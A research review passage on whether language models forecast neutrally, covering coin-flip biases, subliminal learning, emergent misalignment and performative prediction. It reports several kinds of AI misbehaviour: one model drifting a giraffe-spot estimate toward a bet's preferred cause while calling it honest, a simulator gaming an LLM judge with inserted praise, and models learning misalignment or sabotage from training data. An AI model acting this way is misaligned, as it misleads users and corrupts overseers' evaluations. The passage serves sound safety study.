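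Nguyen proposes investigating this by training the same base model to play several characters with different tastes. If the lean stayed the same for all of them, it would probably come from the network. If it followed each character's tastes, fixed preferences in the network would be an unlikely cause, although training might still change the network's preferences along with the character's. *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (2026) provides indirect evidence. It used probes, simple formulas that estimate from a network's internal activity how much a persona likes a task. When researchers applied a probe trained on one persona to another, its errors were skewed towards the preferences of the persona it was trained on, with no special pull towards the Assistant. That counts against a fixed layer of Assistant-like preferences beneath every character, but the study measured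 how much personas liked tasks, not how they predicted events.

Another experiment could change what determines the outcome by having a program pick one of the two tasks at random and print its choice in a terminal. Nobody could misreport the result, and the next token would be environment text. If the Assistant's traits mainly affect predictions of what people say, the lean should be strong when a user chooses freely and weak when the program prints the choice. If the network predicts that events in general will go the Assistant's way, the lean should also appear in its predictions of the printed result and of a coin toss between two strangers over a job that no AI will do. A lean that appeared only when the network would have to do the task itself would suggest preferences about its own work. Nguyen leaves a version of the coin toss with third parties for later research, but the version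 with the program matters more for whether environment prediction is neutral.

### Errors learned from how people talk about chance

Base models also mispredict coin flips, even though they show little preference between the tasks. Gupta, Corona and colleagues (2025), in *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian*, gave several models 50 wordings of an unfinished sentence such as "I flipped a coin and it landed on". Every model favoured heads. The base models usually gave heads a probability of 60 to 80 per cent, even when the prompt said the coin was biased and gave the odds.

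*Heads, Tails, and AI Fails* (2024) cites an earlier finding that people also favour heads, starting more than 80 per cent of the sequences they make up when imagining coin tosses with it. Llama 3 exaggerated this bias, producing heads in all 660 tosses at ordinary settings. Log loss rewards a model for predicting the next word accurately, so if writers mention heads more often than tails, a 70 per cent forecast of heads may be rewarded even though it is wrong for the coin itself.

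Evidence in the prompt can correct much of the error. With no initial reason to favour either side, the best estimate of the chance of heads after *h* heads in *t* tosses is (1 + *h*) / (2 + *t*), so two heads in ten tosses give 3/12, or 25 per cent. Gupta and colleagues found that the models updated roughly according to this formula, but gave extra weight to recent tosses. Three earlier results in the prompt brought the models considerably closer to the right odds, although 100 did not correct them completely. In *BayesBench* (2026), which also ran up to 100 tosses, small models often stayed too close to 50 per cent, while large ones often became too confident.

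The lean towards heads therefore behaves like a poor starting assumption that evidence can revise. It is unknown whether evidence can also revise the lean towards harmless tasks. Researchers could test this by adding a record of 100 fair tosses to the poisoning prompt. If the record corrected the preference for the word "heads" but not the preference for the harmless outcome, the two preferences would have different causes.

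Comparing a model's choices across languages is another way to distinguish a habit learned from text from a preference for what happens after the choice, because the preference should not depend on the language of the request, while the habit easily could. *Evaluating Stochastic Collapse and Implicit Bias in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) found that several models chose almost evenly among the options in one language but hardly varied their choices in another. Kimi-k2.5, for example, picked nearly uniformly from the whole numbers between −10 and 10 when asked in English, but not at all uniformly in Chinese.

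### How assistant training changes prediction

Researchers knew before the coin-toss experiments that turning a base model into an assistant could make it a worse predictor. *Predicting vs. Acting* (Li, Shi and colleagues, 2024) compared Llama 2 and OLMo base models with versions trained through reinforcement learning to produce replies that people rate highly. The assistants were worse at predicting web pages, encyclopedia articles, recent news stories and even conversations with assistants, the kind of text closest to their own training. Further training on each type of text did not close the gap.

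Li and colleagues suggest that writing a long, coherent reply requires a model to make its own future words predictable. When the assistants continued text they had written, they gave the most likely next token an average probability of nearly 0.9, compared with less than 0.7 for base models. Their answers to the same question also shared long passages word for word, as if they followed a common outline. This makes them poor at predicting what other writers will say, since other writers do not follow that outline. This loss of accuracy does not bias the assistants toward predicting outcomes they prefer.

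Later studies found a similar loss on tasks that require unpredictable choices. In *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity*, West and Potts (2025) reported that base models did better than aligned models at picking random numbers and at games such as rock-paper-scissors, where a predictable player loses. Models that scored higher on common benchmarks tended to do worse on these tasks.

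Ansari (2026), in *3, 7, 14, 17, 42*, measured the effect more exactly by calculating the probability of every possible answer instead of sampling answers. In all 15 pairs of base and post-trained models, post-training made the choice of a random number less uniform. When the base version of one small Gemma model was asked for a number from 1 to 30, only 13.5 per cent of its probability would have had to move to make every number equally likely. The post-trained version almost always chose 17, so 96.6 per cent would have had to move.

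Some of these habits resemble human ones. Ansari cites surveys in which 28.4 per cent of 1,770 people asked for a digit chose 7, perhaps because it seems less obvious. Base models already avoided the lowest and highest numbers in a range to some extent, and post-trained models almost never chose them. Base models did not generally avoid round numbers, but post-trained models almost never chose multiples of ten. Post-training can therefore create a new bias about chance as well as strengthen one learned from text.

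When a language model is asked for a random number, it can strongly favour some numbers without having a preference about outcomes, because nothing good or bad follows from the choice. Picking a number is also an action, and a model may do it badly even when it can describe a fair choice. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) reports that a model asked for a random number from 1 to 100 chose 42 in 78 per cent of attempts. When the prompt ruled out 42, it chose 37 in 52 per cent of attempts.

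### Estimates of real quantities

People mostly ask models about quantities they can't check, unlike the known odds of a coin toss. In *Value Leakage*, Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026) asked models how many spots there are on all living giraffes, with the user adding that a bet depended on the estimate. In one version, an estimate above a stated threshold sent money to a good cause and one below it sent money to a bad cause. In the other, the causes were reversed. The number of spots is the same in both versions, so any systematic difference between the answers must come from the bet.

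Most models gave different estimates in the two versions. In one run, Claude Opus 4.6 needed an estimate below 40 million to send money to the good cause. In the summary of its reasoning, the estimate starts at 54 million spots, drops to 52.6, 48 and 41 million, and ends at 36 million. The summary repeatedly describes the estimate as honest and independent of the bet. A Qwen model in a similar position wrote in its reasoning that it was aiming for the good cause.

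An unbiased predictor can produce biased answers if something else determines when it stops estimating. Suppose each new estimate is equally likely to fall on either side of the threshold, and a model estimates once more whenever the first estimate falls on the side it doesn't prefer. It will finish on the preferred side 75 per cent of the time (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5). The giraffe result therefore shows that preferences affected the answer, but not that they affected the forecast behind it. The answer also determines where the money goes, so giving it is an action with consequences.

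Another test comes closer to a pure forecast. A user mentions a possible investment and asks how likely the "AI bubble" is to pop, meaning a collapse in the value of AI companies. The answer can't prevent a crash, though it can influence where the user invests. Claude models gave a lower probability when the investment was in Anthropic than when it was in OpenAI. GPT models showed no such bias, and Gemini 3.1 Pro was slightly biased against its own developer, Google. Betley and colleagues note that many of the biases they found are small and that they designed most of the tests using Claude, so the results don't rank models fairly. The tests also measure what the Assistant tells a user. A network might still predict the same event neutrally when it continues a financial table.

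Cho and Koshiyama (2026), in *OptimismBench*, tried to measure wishful forecasts across many everyday situations. They asked models for the probability of a good outcome, such as passing an exam, and separately for the probability of the matching bad outcome. Their score is the stated probability of the good outcome minus the probability implied by the second answer, which is 100% minus that answer. By this measure, they call 14 of 16 models optimistic and two large Claude models pessimistic.

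The score cannot support those labels. Written out, it is

score = P(good) − (100 − P(bad)) = P(good) + P(bad) − 100,

which stays the same if the two answers change places. A model that gives success 60 and failure 50 scores +10, and so does a model that gives success 50 and failure 60. If the true odds are even, a model that gives success 80 and failure 20 is wildly optimistic but scores 0. What the score detects is whether a model's two probabilities add up to more than 100.

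The study still contains useful evidence about consistency. Post-training lowered the score in all five pairs of Qwen models and raised it in all four pairs of Llama models, so post-training affects how models assign probabilities. When the question stated the odds, every model repeated them correctly. A test for optimism would need to keep the event the same and change only which outcome is welcome, as the giraffe question does.

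### Mistakes in simulated environments

When a model simulates computers or physical surroundings, its errors count against neutrality only if they depend on how desirable the outcome is. A simulator can therefore be wrong most of the time and still be neutral in this sense. For example, a weather forecaster who overstates the chance of rain by ten points every day has a faulty method, but one who does so only when hoping for a cancelled cricket match is letting a preference change the forecast.

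*EnvSimBench* (Liu, Hui and colleagues, 2026) gave seven leading models the complete state of a simulated system, such as a program for managing investment funds, along with a command and the code that carries it out. The models had to predict the system's reply and list every change to its stored data, without first reasoning in writing. When nothing was supposed to change, their predictions of the stored data were right at least 97 per cent of the time. With one change, accuracy fell to between 36 and 72 per cent, depending on the model. With five changes, no model exceeded 4 per cent. Accuracy recovered somewhat for a few larger updates, mainly those that repeated one simple change many times.

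Many of the wrong predictions listed no changes. In others, the models missed side effects or had no access to details such as the exact time on the system's clock. Some models often predicted the visible reply correctly but got the hidden data wrong, so an agent training in such a simulation would not detect the mistake.

A tendency to expect no change would make a model overlook an accidental deletion as readily as a successful payment, so it is different from a preference for good news. The benchmark also includes 20 commands that fail, and all seven models correctly predicted that these would leave the data unchanged. Six of them predicted the exact error message in at least 80 per cent of cases, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 usually left out the formatting around it. A simulator that expected every command to succeed would have done much worse. However, 20 cases is a small sample, and the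 code in the prompt left little room for preferences to affect the predictions. Liu and colleagues also did not compare errors by how welcome each outcome would be, which a test of neutrality would require.

A clearer distortion arose when Qwen Team used another language model to judge their simulator's predictions. The simulator learned to add text that a real terminal would not print, including praise such as "operation completed successfully with all fields correctly populated" and terms from the judge's instructions that tended to earn higher scores.

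Qwen Team limited this distortion in three ways. Programs, which praise could not influence, checked some predictions for correctness. Where only one form of output was correct, the judge had to compare the prediction exactly with the real output, so praise earned no reward. Strict markers also separated the predicted output from the simulator's reasoning, and the judge received only the output. Because the distortion followed what the judge rewarded, it counts against the neutrality of a simulator trained this way, but not against the neutrality of pretraining, which uses no judge.

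Simulators of robots provide the most direct evidence of predictions that favour success. In *MiraBench*, Yang, Shen and colleagues (2026) tested models that generate a video of the outcome of a robot's action. They altered actions so that the task should fail, for example by weakening the robot's grip or releasing an object too early, and then checked whether the video showed the failure. Two versions of a model called DreamDojo showed success in about 87 per cent of these cases, while a model called Wan 2.1 did so in only 13 per cent. But in a smaller trial, Wan 2.1's videos were so poor that viewers might not have recognised a success, so the 13 per cent figure may overstate how well it predicts failure.

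Yang and colleagues blame the training data. Researchers who record robots usually keep successful demonstrations and discard failures, so a model can learn that a scene with a cup and a robot hand normally ends with the cup in the right place. If that expectation is strong enough, it outweighs the evidence of a weak grip. One result supports this explanation. Further training on recordings of one type of robot raised the smaller DreamDojo model's rate of completing normal tasks from 14 to 92 per cent, while the share of failures it showed correctly fell from 49 to 23 per cent.

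In these recordings, the outcome people want is also the most common one, so the model's errors favor that outcome but don't show that the model prefers it. The same is true of the forecasts learned after researchers had deleted short files. Training the same model mostly on failures would separate the effect of frequency from that of preference. If it then predicted that firm grips would fail, its errors would reflect how common each outcome was in training. If it still predicted success for weak grips, despite having few successes to learn from, a preference for success would be a more plausible explanation.

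## Whether numbers, code and tables can pass on traits

Number sequences are a good test of whether training data can be free of dispositions, because they contain no opinions for a model to copy. In 2025 Cloud and colleagues found that training on such sequences could still change a model's favourite animal, an effect they called subliminal learning. Other researchers have since reproduced the effect, proposed causes and disputed how widely it occurs.

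### How number sequences carry a preference

Van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026), in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, started with two copies of one model, a teacher and a student. They gave the teacher a system prompt, a standing instruction placed before the conversation, saying that it loved a certain animal or person and thought about them all the time. They then asked the teacher to continue sequences of numbers and discarded every reply that was not a list of numbers in the requested format. The student trained on 10,000 of the remaining replies, without the system prompt, and then answered questions about its favourite animal, actor or politician. A control student trained on numbers that the same model had written without that prompt.

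When the teacher's prompt was about Donald Trump, a student based on Qwen 2.5 named him in about 78 per cent of its answers, compared with 0.06 per cent for the control student. Most effects were weaker. Gemma students changed less, and Ministral students hardly changed. Qwen students named elephants, dogs and tigers less often after training on numbers from teachers with a preference for those animals. Chess moves also transmitted preferences, though less strongly than numbers. Zhao and Zhong (2026), in *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning*, found transfer through random tokens, chemical symbols, solutions to mathematics problems and Python code.

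No single number reveals the teacher's preference. A simple classifier scored 0.53 at distinguishing a panda-loving teacher's sequences from control sequences, where guessing scores 0.50. But small differences add up over many numbers. Suppose that loving pandas makes the teacher write an even number 52 per cent of the time instead of 50. Each number then adds an average of only 0.0008 nats of evidence for the panda prompt over a neutral one. Over 10,000 lists of ten numbers, the total is 80 nats, so the whole collection is about *e*⁸⁰ times as probable under the panda prompt as under the neutral one.

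*Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) proves the general case. Let P be the probability of a reply under the biased prompt and Q its probability under a neutral one. The average of ln P − ln Q over the biased teacher's replies equals the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two distributions, which is positive whenever the prompt changes the probability of any reply.

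The data can therefore reveal the prompt to anyone with access to the model. Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026), in *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, searched for the system prompt that made a set of number sequences most probable. In 18 of 20 attempts, the prompt they found named the teacher's favourite animal. The method also worked on some data that had not changed the student's preferences, so training does not always pass on a trait that is present in the data.

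### Why the student moves towards the teacher

A model with only two weights, *a* and *b*, can show why a student that starts from the same weights as the teacher should move towards the teacher. Both weights start at 0. The model outputs the number *a* + 2*b*, and its fondness for owls is 3*a* + *b*. A gradient step that increases this fondness changes the weights in the ratio 3 to 1, so it might produce a teacher with *a* = 0.3 and *b* = 0.1. The teacher's fondness for owls is then 1.0, and it outputs 0.5.

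The student's weights, *a* and *b*, both start at 0, and it is trained only to output 0.5. The fastest way to raise its output, *a* + 2*b*, is to change the weights in the ratio 1 to 2, so training ends at *a* = 0.1 and *b* = 0.2. The student's fondness for owls is now 0.5, half the teacher's, although its training data contained nothing about owls.

The same reasoning works with any number of weights. Let *g*ₜ be the gradient of the trait and *g*ₙ the gradient of the number. A small teacher step ε*g*ₜ changes the teacher's number by ε(*g*ₙ · *g*ₜ). Matching that change moves the student along *g*ₙ, by an amount proportional to it, and so changes the student's trait by an amount proportional to

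ε(*g*ₙ · *g*ₜ)².

Because a square is never negative, learning the teacher's number makes the student like owls more even if liking owls lowers that number. A student with different starting weights has different gradients, so the square becomes a product of two unrelated numbers, which may be negative. This fits the finding that transfer is strongest when teacher and student start as the same model.

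If the 0.5 came from a thermometer instead, the student would take the same step, and its fondness for owls would rise by the same amount. But a reading of −0.5 would lower it equally, and the weather does not depend on how the model represents owls. The square therefore disappears, and there is no longer a reason to expect the trait to change in a particular direction. This means the argument does not apply to a log produced by an ordinary program. It does not follow that such logs are disposition-free, because in this example learning any number changed the weights that also control the trait.

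The calculation covers one small training step, but real training takes thousands. Kitkana and Arora (2026), in *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, tested whether its result holds for longer training in a small network that reads handwritten digits. The network has ten outputs for the digits and three spare outputs with no meaning. They trained a teacher to recognise digits, then trained a student with the same starting weights to match only the teacher's three spare outputs on images of random noise. The student then recognised 55 per cent of real digits, compared with 10 per cent by guessing. The gradients for matching the spare outputs and for reading digits were nearly perpendicular, with an average cosine of 0.0075. When the researchers removed the small part that the two gradients shared, accuracy fell to 10 per cent, but the student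 still matched the spare outputs as well as before.

In most language-model experiments, the teacher differs from the student in its prompt rather than its weights. Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) connect the two cases in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*. They found that a prompt such as "You love cats" acts much like a steering vector, a fixed list of numbers added to the network's internal activity. A student trained on the teacher's sequences learns a similar vector, and undoing the student's change along that vector removed more than half of its new preference. Students learned even random vectors, which had no recognisable effect on their preferences. Adding a model's own vector for a trait reliably helped it predict numbers it had written with that trait, but helped less reliably with numbers from a different model. Blank and colleagues attribute this to differences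 in how models represent the same concept.

A log can therefore pass on a trait by this route only if a model helped produce it. Terminal output simulated by a language model meets this condition, unlike output from a real terminal. If a developer trains a new version of a model on an older version's simulated output, such as directory listings, the new version may pick up the older one's quirks, provided both started from the same weights.

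### A dispute about low-rank training

In June 2026 Nief and three colleagues argued that the effect was largely a by-product of the training method. Most of the experiments use low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, which leaves the model's original weights alone and learns a small correction to them. In Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, the formula for each weight matrix W₀ is

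W = W₀ + (α/*r*)BA,

where α sets the size of the correction. The rank *r* is the number of columns in B and of rows in A, and it limits how many independent directions the correction can use. For a matrix of 1,000 by 1,000 weights, a correction of rank 8 has 16,000 adjustable numbers instead of a million.

Nief and colleagues found that transfer rose with rank and then fell. A preference for cats passed on best at rank 8 and a preference for eagles at rank 64, and neither passed on under full fine-tuning, which adjusts all the weights. The effect also depended on the system prompt. Qwen's default prompt identifies the model as Qwen, created by Alibaba Cloud. The table shows the share of answers that named a wolf after rank-32 training on numbers from a wolf-loving model. Before this training, the share was 8.9 per cent.

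| Prompt during training | Prompt during testing | Answers naming a wolf (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen | Qwen | 50.4 |
| Qwen | ChatGPT | 19.9 |
| Qwen | None | 12.9 |
| Claude | Claude | 74.4 |
| Nonsense sentences | The same nonsense | 10.8 |

Even the 19.9 per cent may have little to do with training on the wolf-lover's numbers under the name Qwen. When tested as ChatGPT, students trained with no system prompt named wolves almost as often (18.8 per cent), so the name ChatGPT may itself encourage the answer. In other tests, most of the effect disappeared when the researchers switched off the LoRA correction only at the word "Qwen". The student seems to associate the preference with the name it had during training.

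Five months later, Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026) showed in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* that the rise and fall came from the choice of learning rate, which sets the size of each training step. Low ranks need larger steps. When they tuned the learning rate separately for each rank, transfer was strongest at rank 1 and weakened as rank increased. After training on 25,800 sequences from a cat-loving teacher, a rank-1 student named cats 87 per cent of the time, while a fully fine-tuned student did so 3 per cent of the time. For each rank they reported the result at the learning rate that gave the strongest preference, so these figures show how large the effect can be rather than what an ordinary training run would produce.

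LoRA was not essential. High-rank students that had barely acquired the preference acquired it strongly when the researchers penalised large weight changes. Training on more distinct sequences also helped, but repeating the same ones did not. Feng and colleagues suggest that all these measures favour simple solutions. Liking cats may be a simpler way to reproduce the teacher's numbers than learning many small facts about digits. In *Subliminal Steering*, Morgulis and Hewitt (2026) obtained transfer even with full fine-tuning by adding a steering vector to the teacher instead of prompting it.

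This affects how far the results extend to other kinds of training. Pretraining adjusts all the weights, which weakened the effect in these experiments, but it also uses far more data, which strengthened it. But pretraining normally starts from random weights, so the people or models that wrote the training text do not share the new model's starting point. That condition is easier to meet in later stages, when a company trains a model on text from another model that had the same starting point.

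### A topic or an attitude

A student that names cats more often may have acquired a liking for cats or merely a tendency to think of them. Amjith, Hamidieh and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities*, separated the two by telling some teachers to love cats and others to hate them. After training on numbers alone, students of the cat-lovers named a cat as an animal they loved in 42 per cent of answers and students of the cat-haters in 39 per cent, compared with 8 per cent for the original model. Attitude mattered more for the colour crimson, which the lovers' students named as a favourite in 65 per cent of answers and the haters' students in 3 per cent.

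The researchers also used these students as the part of an image generator that reads the user's description. With a cat student, the prompt "My favorite cute creature" produced cats 8.9 percentage points more often. Again, students of both cat-lovers and cat-haters increased the number of cats, although the cat-lovers' students had a larger effect. Training on numbers can therefore change what a model draws, but it mostly passes on the topic of cats rather than whether the teacher loved or hated them.

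Zhao and Zhong similarly found that a teacher that loved emerald could raise the probability of "green" more than that of "emerald". In 75 per cent of 900 combinations of teacher and experimental condition, some other trait gained more than the teacher's own, so counting only the intended answer can miss much of the change.

Traits can also pass through scores, without the student copying any of the teacher's text. In Kim and Choi (2026), *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*, a student writes eight lists of numbers or invented syllables at a time, and a copy of its base model with a preference for one animal scores them. Training makes the higher-scoring lists more likely. To first order, each list changes the student's preference by its relative score times the effect of making that list more likely, and these changes add up. Of 46 valid combinations of model, animals and method, 17 showed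 transfer at the researchers' strict threshold. The changes were small. Several were close to 0.035 on the researchers' scale, a shift that alters the odds between two animals' names by about 7 per cent.

The animal a judge was told to love affected whether the judge preferred larger or smaller numbers, and telling the judge to hate that animal instead mostly didn't change the preference. Qwen Team's simulator of computer systems also learned from a language model's scores, so its predictions of terminal output could pick up a judge's quirks too. However, Kim and Choi did not detect transfer from judges of a different model family.

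More serious traits can also pass through numbers. Liu, Dong and colleagues prompted a teacher model to be malicious and trained a student model on its number sequences. The student gave misaligned answers to ordinary questions 29.55 per cent of the time. Penalising movement in the direction of the trait during training reduced this to 6.45 per cent, with little loss of accuracy on the number task.

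### From insecure code to broad misalignment

Training a model on code can change its character, and the change depends on what the code means. If developers train an assistant to answer simple programming requests with insecure code, it may start to express a wish to harm people or take over the world. Researchers call this emergent misalignment, because narrow training produces bad behaviour far outside the training task. Marks and colleagues explain it by the sort of character who would give such an answer. Somebody who slips security holes into a stranger's program is more likely to be malicious in other ways, so the training makes the Assistant more like a malicious person.

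Their explanation also accounts for why one remedy works. If the user in the training examples explicitly asks for insecure code, perhaps for a lesson on security, the same code no longer makes the model broadly misaligned. The model learns the same tokens, but writing them is now just doing what the user asked. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) gives further support. When a direction in the network linked to a bad persona was blocked during training, broad misalignment fell from 4.75 to 1.6 per cent, although the model still learned the narrow coding task. Blocking a random direction left it at 4.4 per cent.

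Betley, Tan and colleagues, who discovered emergent misalignment in 2025, also produced it with lists of numbers. They prompted a model to be evil and asked it to continue number sequences. Its continuations often included notorious numbers such as 666, the biblical number of the beast, and 911, which recalls the attacks of 11 September 2001. Models trained on these lists sometimes gave misaligned answers, mainly to questions formatted like the training prompts.

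People can recognise what such numbers stand for, so this effect doesn't have to depend on shared starting weights, but it does depend on somebody having chosen the numbers. If `wc` prints 666 because a file has 666 lines, a model that has learned how `wc` works has no reason to infer an evil author.

Newer replications confirm emergent misalignment but find it sensitive to details. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports that a small number of correct answers is enough to suppress it. In *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), a few good examples also seemed to reverse the misalignment at once, but much of that speed came from a difference in answer length. With lengths matched, models could go through repeated cycles of misalignment and recovery. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) reports that recasting advice as code, or code as advice, sharply reduced misalignment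 even though the content stayed the same.

Training on harmless examples can weaken good behaviour too. *Introspecting Alignment Shifts Beyond Behaviors Implanted Through Fine-Tuning* (2026) finds that training on tasks that are not necessarily harmful often makes models riskier, although the two models tested became safer on copyright on average. In *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion* (2026), every training example was appropriate in its own setting, but the models carried the behaviour into settings where it was wrong. On questions about gender equality, the share of misaligned answers rose from at most 3.4 per cent to at least 29.2 per cent.

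Unlike a list of numbers, those examples contained behaviour that a student model could learn. The control students in van der Weijden and colleagues' experiment suggest that training on numbers alone has less effect. Qwen refused to name a favourite politician in about 20 to 25 per cent of cases, both before and after training on numbers from a teacher without a special prompt. Refusals fell only when the teacher had a favourite politician. This is one kind of refusal in one model, but it counts against the idea that the number-list format alone weakens an assistant's restraint.

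### Numbers as the Assistant's own answers

In all these experiments on numbers and code, the user asks for a list or a program and the Assistant writes it, which limits what the results reveal about environment text. In the reproduction by van der Weijden and colleagues, for example, the loss covers only the reply. The numbers are demonstrations of how the Assistant responds, even though they look like machine output. For a model trained on them, they can be evidence about the Assistant's character, which a thermometer reading could not reasonably be.

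Evidence from agents' transcripts does not settle whether tools' outputs can pass on traits. *Filtering Harmful Actions Isn't Enough* (2026) trained a Llama model on records of agents using tools, then tested it in scenarios where it could leak information. The leak rate rose from 4.6 per cent to about 24 per cent after training on records with harmful actions filtered out, and to 15.5 per cent after training on records that were benign from the start. But these records contain the agent's own decisions as well as the tools' outputs, so the increase may come entirely from the decisions.

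Two findings suggest that the way data is presented affects whether it passes on a trait. The same insecure code has different effects depending on whether the user asked for it, and Nief and colleagues found that transfer through numbers disappeared when they left out the formatting that marks a conversation's turns, which raw logs also lack. But in the digit experiment, which involved no conversation or character, the student still learned from meaningless outputs. So there is at least one way for a model to pick up a trait without inferring who is speaking.

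The Assistant can also learn from text in which it is not the speaker. *Story Imprinting* (2026) trained models on stories about human characters. In 100 of 6,000 stories, a helpful character gave subtly harmful advice after being insulted. The Assistant then did the same in 16 per cent of conversations with users who insulted it, compared with 0.9 per cent after training on stories without sabotage. In another experiment, a character never mentioned disliking spreadsheets but showed it through body language, and the Assistant became less likely to choose spreadsheet tasks. However, the main experiments presented each story as the Assistant's reply to a request for a story.

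The Assistant picked up more from characters that resembled it. When helpful characters talked about bees and dismissive ones talked about crows, it mostly picked up the habit of talking about bees. A weather station resembles the Assistant even less than a dismissive person does, so its readings might have little influence. The experiment didn't test this, because it compared only human characters.

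Statements about an assistant can also shape its behavior. Marks and colleagues recount that Berglund and colleagues trained a model on many paraphrases of the statement that an assistant called Pangolin responds in German. When told to be Pangolin, the model answered in German, although it had never trained on examples of doing so. A table listing assistants' names and languages might have the same effect, passing on traits through ordinary facts about the Assistant.

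The two explanations predict different results in a direct test that would keep the numbers the same and change only where they appear. In one version the Assistant would write the numbers, and in another it would run a program that returned them. The loss would cover only the numbers in both versions. Some numbers would come from an owl-loving copy of the model and others from a real program, such as a random number generator. Zhang and colleagues have trained models on real terminal output, but they measured only how many tasks the models solved. Nobody appears to have published the version that measures dispositions.

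| Source of the numbers | Place in the training text | If shared weights carry the trait | If the model infers who is speaking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owl-loving copy | Assistant's reply | More owls | More owls |
| Owl-loving copy | Program's output | More owls | Little change |
| Real program | Assistant's reply | No consistent direction | Perhaps a more machine-like Assistant |
| Real program | Program's output | No consistent direction | Little change |

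The same design would work for code. An insecure function could appear either as the Assistant's answer or as the contents of a file that the Assistant opens. If only the first version led to broad misalignment, the harm would come from training on examples of the Assistant writing bad code rather than from learning to predict bad code in general.

Preferences learned under one system prompt can disappear under another, so a student trained on program output might seem unchanged only because the test conversation contained no program. Researchers would have to ask their questions both with and without a program call beforehand, and ask about honesty and refusals as well as owls. They would also need to train many students on the real program's numbers and measure the spread between runs as well as the mean, because the mean would not move if half the students became slightly more honest and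 half slightly less.

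## When a prediction becomes an action

Even if a forecaster has no goals, its forecasts can change the outcomes they predict when people act on them. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, call such forecasts performative. In their example, a bank estimates that a loan applicant is likely to default and therefore charges a high interest rate, which makes default more likely. A forecast can also prevent what it predicts, as when drivers avoid a road because an app predicts a traffic jam there.

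The proof that the best forecast ignores wishes assumes that forecasts don't affect the events they predict, just as guessing the number of lines in a file doesn't change that number. According to *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025), most work on scoring forecasts makes the same assumption, though a 1956 paper was unusual in stating it.

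### Two forecasts that both come true

Suppose a newspaper publishes a model's estimate of the chance that a certain bank will fail this month. If the estimate is below 50 per cent, depositors stay calm and the bank has a 5 per cent chance of failing. Otherwise, many of them withdraw their money and the chance is 90 per cent. A published forecast of either 5 or 90 per cent would therefore be correct. Studying the bank's accounts more closely would not help the model choose between them, because whichever one is published becomes correct.

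The two forecasts have different expected log losses:

5 per cent: −0.05 ln 0.05 − 0.95 ln 0.95 ≈ 0.20 nats

90 per cent: −0.90 ln 0.90 − 0.10 ln 0.10 ≈ 0.33 nats

A forecaster with the lowest possible loss would publish 5 per cent, and the bank would probably survive. The forecaster would choose that figure only because it makes the outcome easier to predict, not out of concern for the depositors. If another bank failed 20 per cent of the time after a calm forecast and 99 per cent of the time after an alarming one, the expected losses would be 0.50 and 0.06 nats. The forecaster would then publish the alarming forecast, and the bank would almost certainly fail. In both cases its predictions are preference-free, because it ignores how desirable the outcome is, but its choice of forecast largely determines whether the bank survives.

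The example simplifies one in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023), in which a bank has three self-fulfilling forecasts, at 10, 60 and 90 per cent. Under the log loss, 10 and 90 per cent tie for best, so the score is the same whether the bank will probably survive or probably fail.

The forecast with the best expected score may not match the real probability. Suppose the only self-fulfilling forecast is 30 per cent, and each percentage point the forecast falls below that lowers the real chance of failure by 0.3 points. The Brier score penalises a forecast by its squared distance from the outcome, counting failure as 1 and survival as 0. Publishing 30 per cent has an expected penalty of 0.210. Publishing 15 per cent reduces the real chance only to 25.5 per cent, so the forecast is wrong, but its expected penalty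 is lower, at 0.201. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that, under fairly mild assumptions, the best-scoring forecast is almost never exactly honest.

Choosing what to publish is therefore an action, even if the output is only a probability. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) proposes building AI systems that predict without pursuing goals, but acknowledges that even these systems would in effect choose among self-fulfilling prophecies.

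### Which training rewards the easier outcome

Pretraining does not reward a model for influencing events, because the text it learns to predict already exists. Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023), in *Conditioning Predictive Models*, point out that pretraining does not discourage influence either. The training data contains no case in which the model's own forecast should have changed an event but didn't. Depending on how it generalises, a pretrained model asked about next year's share prices might ignore the effect of its answer or look for an answer that remains true after investors have read it.

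Oesterheld and colleagues show that whether further training on real outcomes favours the 5 per cent forecast for the first bank, which has the lower loss, depends on the training method. Suppose the newspaper publishes the model's probability, and the model is then trained on the outcome with the ordinary log-loss gradient. If the model starts at 30 per cent, the bank usually survives and training moves the forecast down towards 5 per cent, but if it starts at 70 per cent, the bank usually fails and training moves the forecast up towards 90 per cent. Each update treats the outcome as given, so the gradient doesn't account for the lower loss that a low forecast would have had.

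If a model tries out different forecasts and reinforcement learning makes the higher-scoring ones more likely, calm forecasts will tend to become more common, because they bring about the outcome that is easier to predict. A developer who trains several models and keeps the one with the best record can produce the same result, even if each model learned by ordinary gradient descent.

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) showed the effect of such selection in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*. In their simplest test, a model repeatedly predicts two random numbers that average zero, so the best prediction for each is zero. But if the model predicts more than 0.5 for one of them, the other stops varying on the next step. The model can therefore make its future task easier by giving a worse prediction now. Models trained by plain gradient descent almost never did this. The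 researchers then trained many models side by side and periodically replaced the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. In large groups, models often learned to make the worse prediction, even though the definition of error had not changed.

Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news service in which seeing an article increases a reader's interest in its topic, and readers who dislike what they see visit less often. Selection among models produced more accurate recommendations, but also larger changes in readers' interests. The researchers built the possibility of such changes into the simulation, so it does not show how large the effect would be on a real news site.

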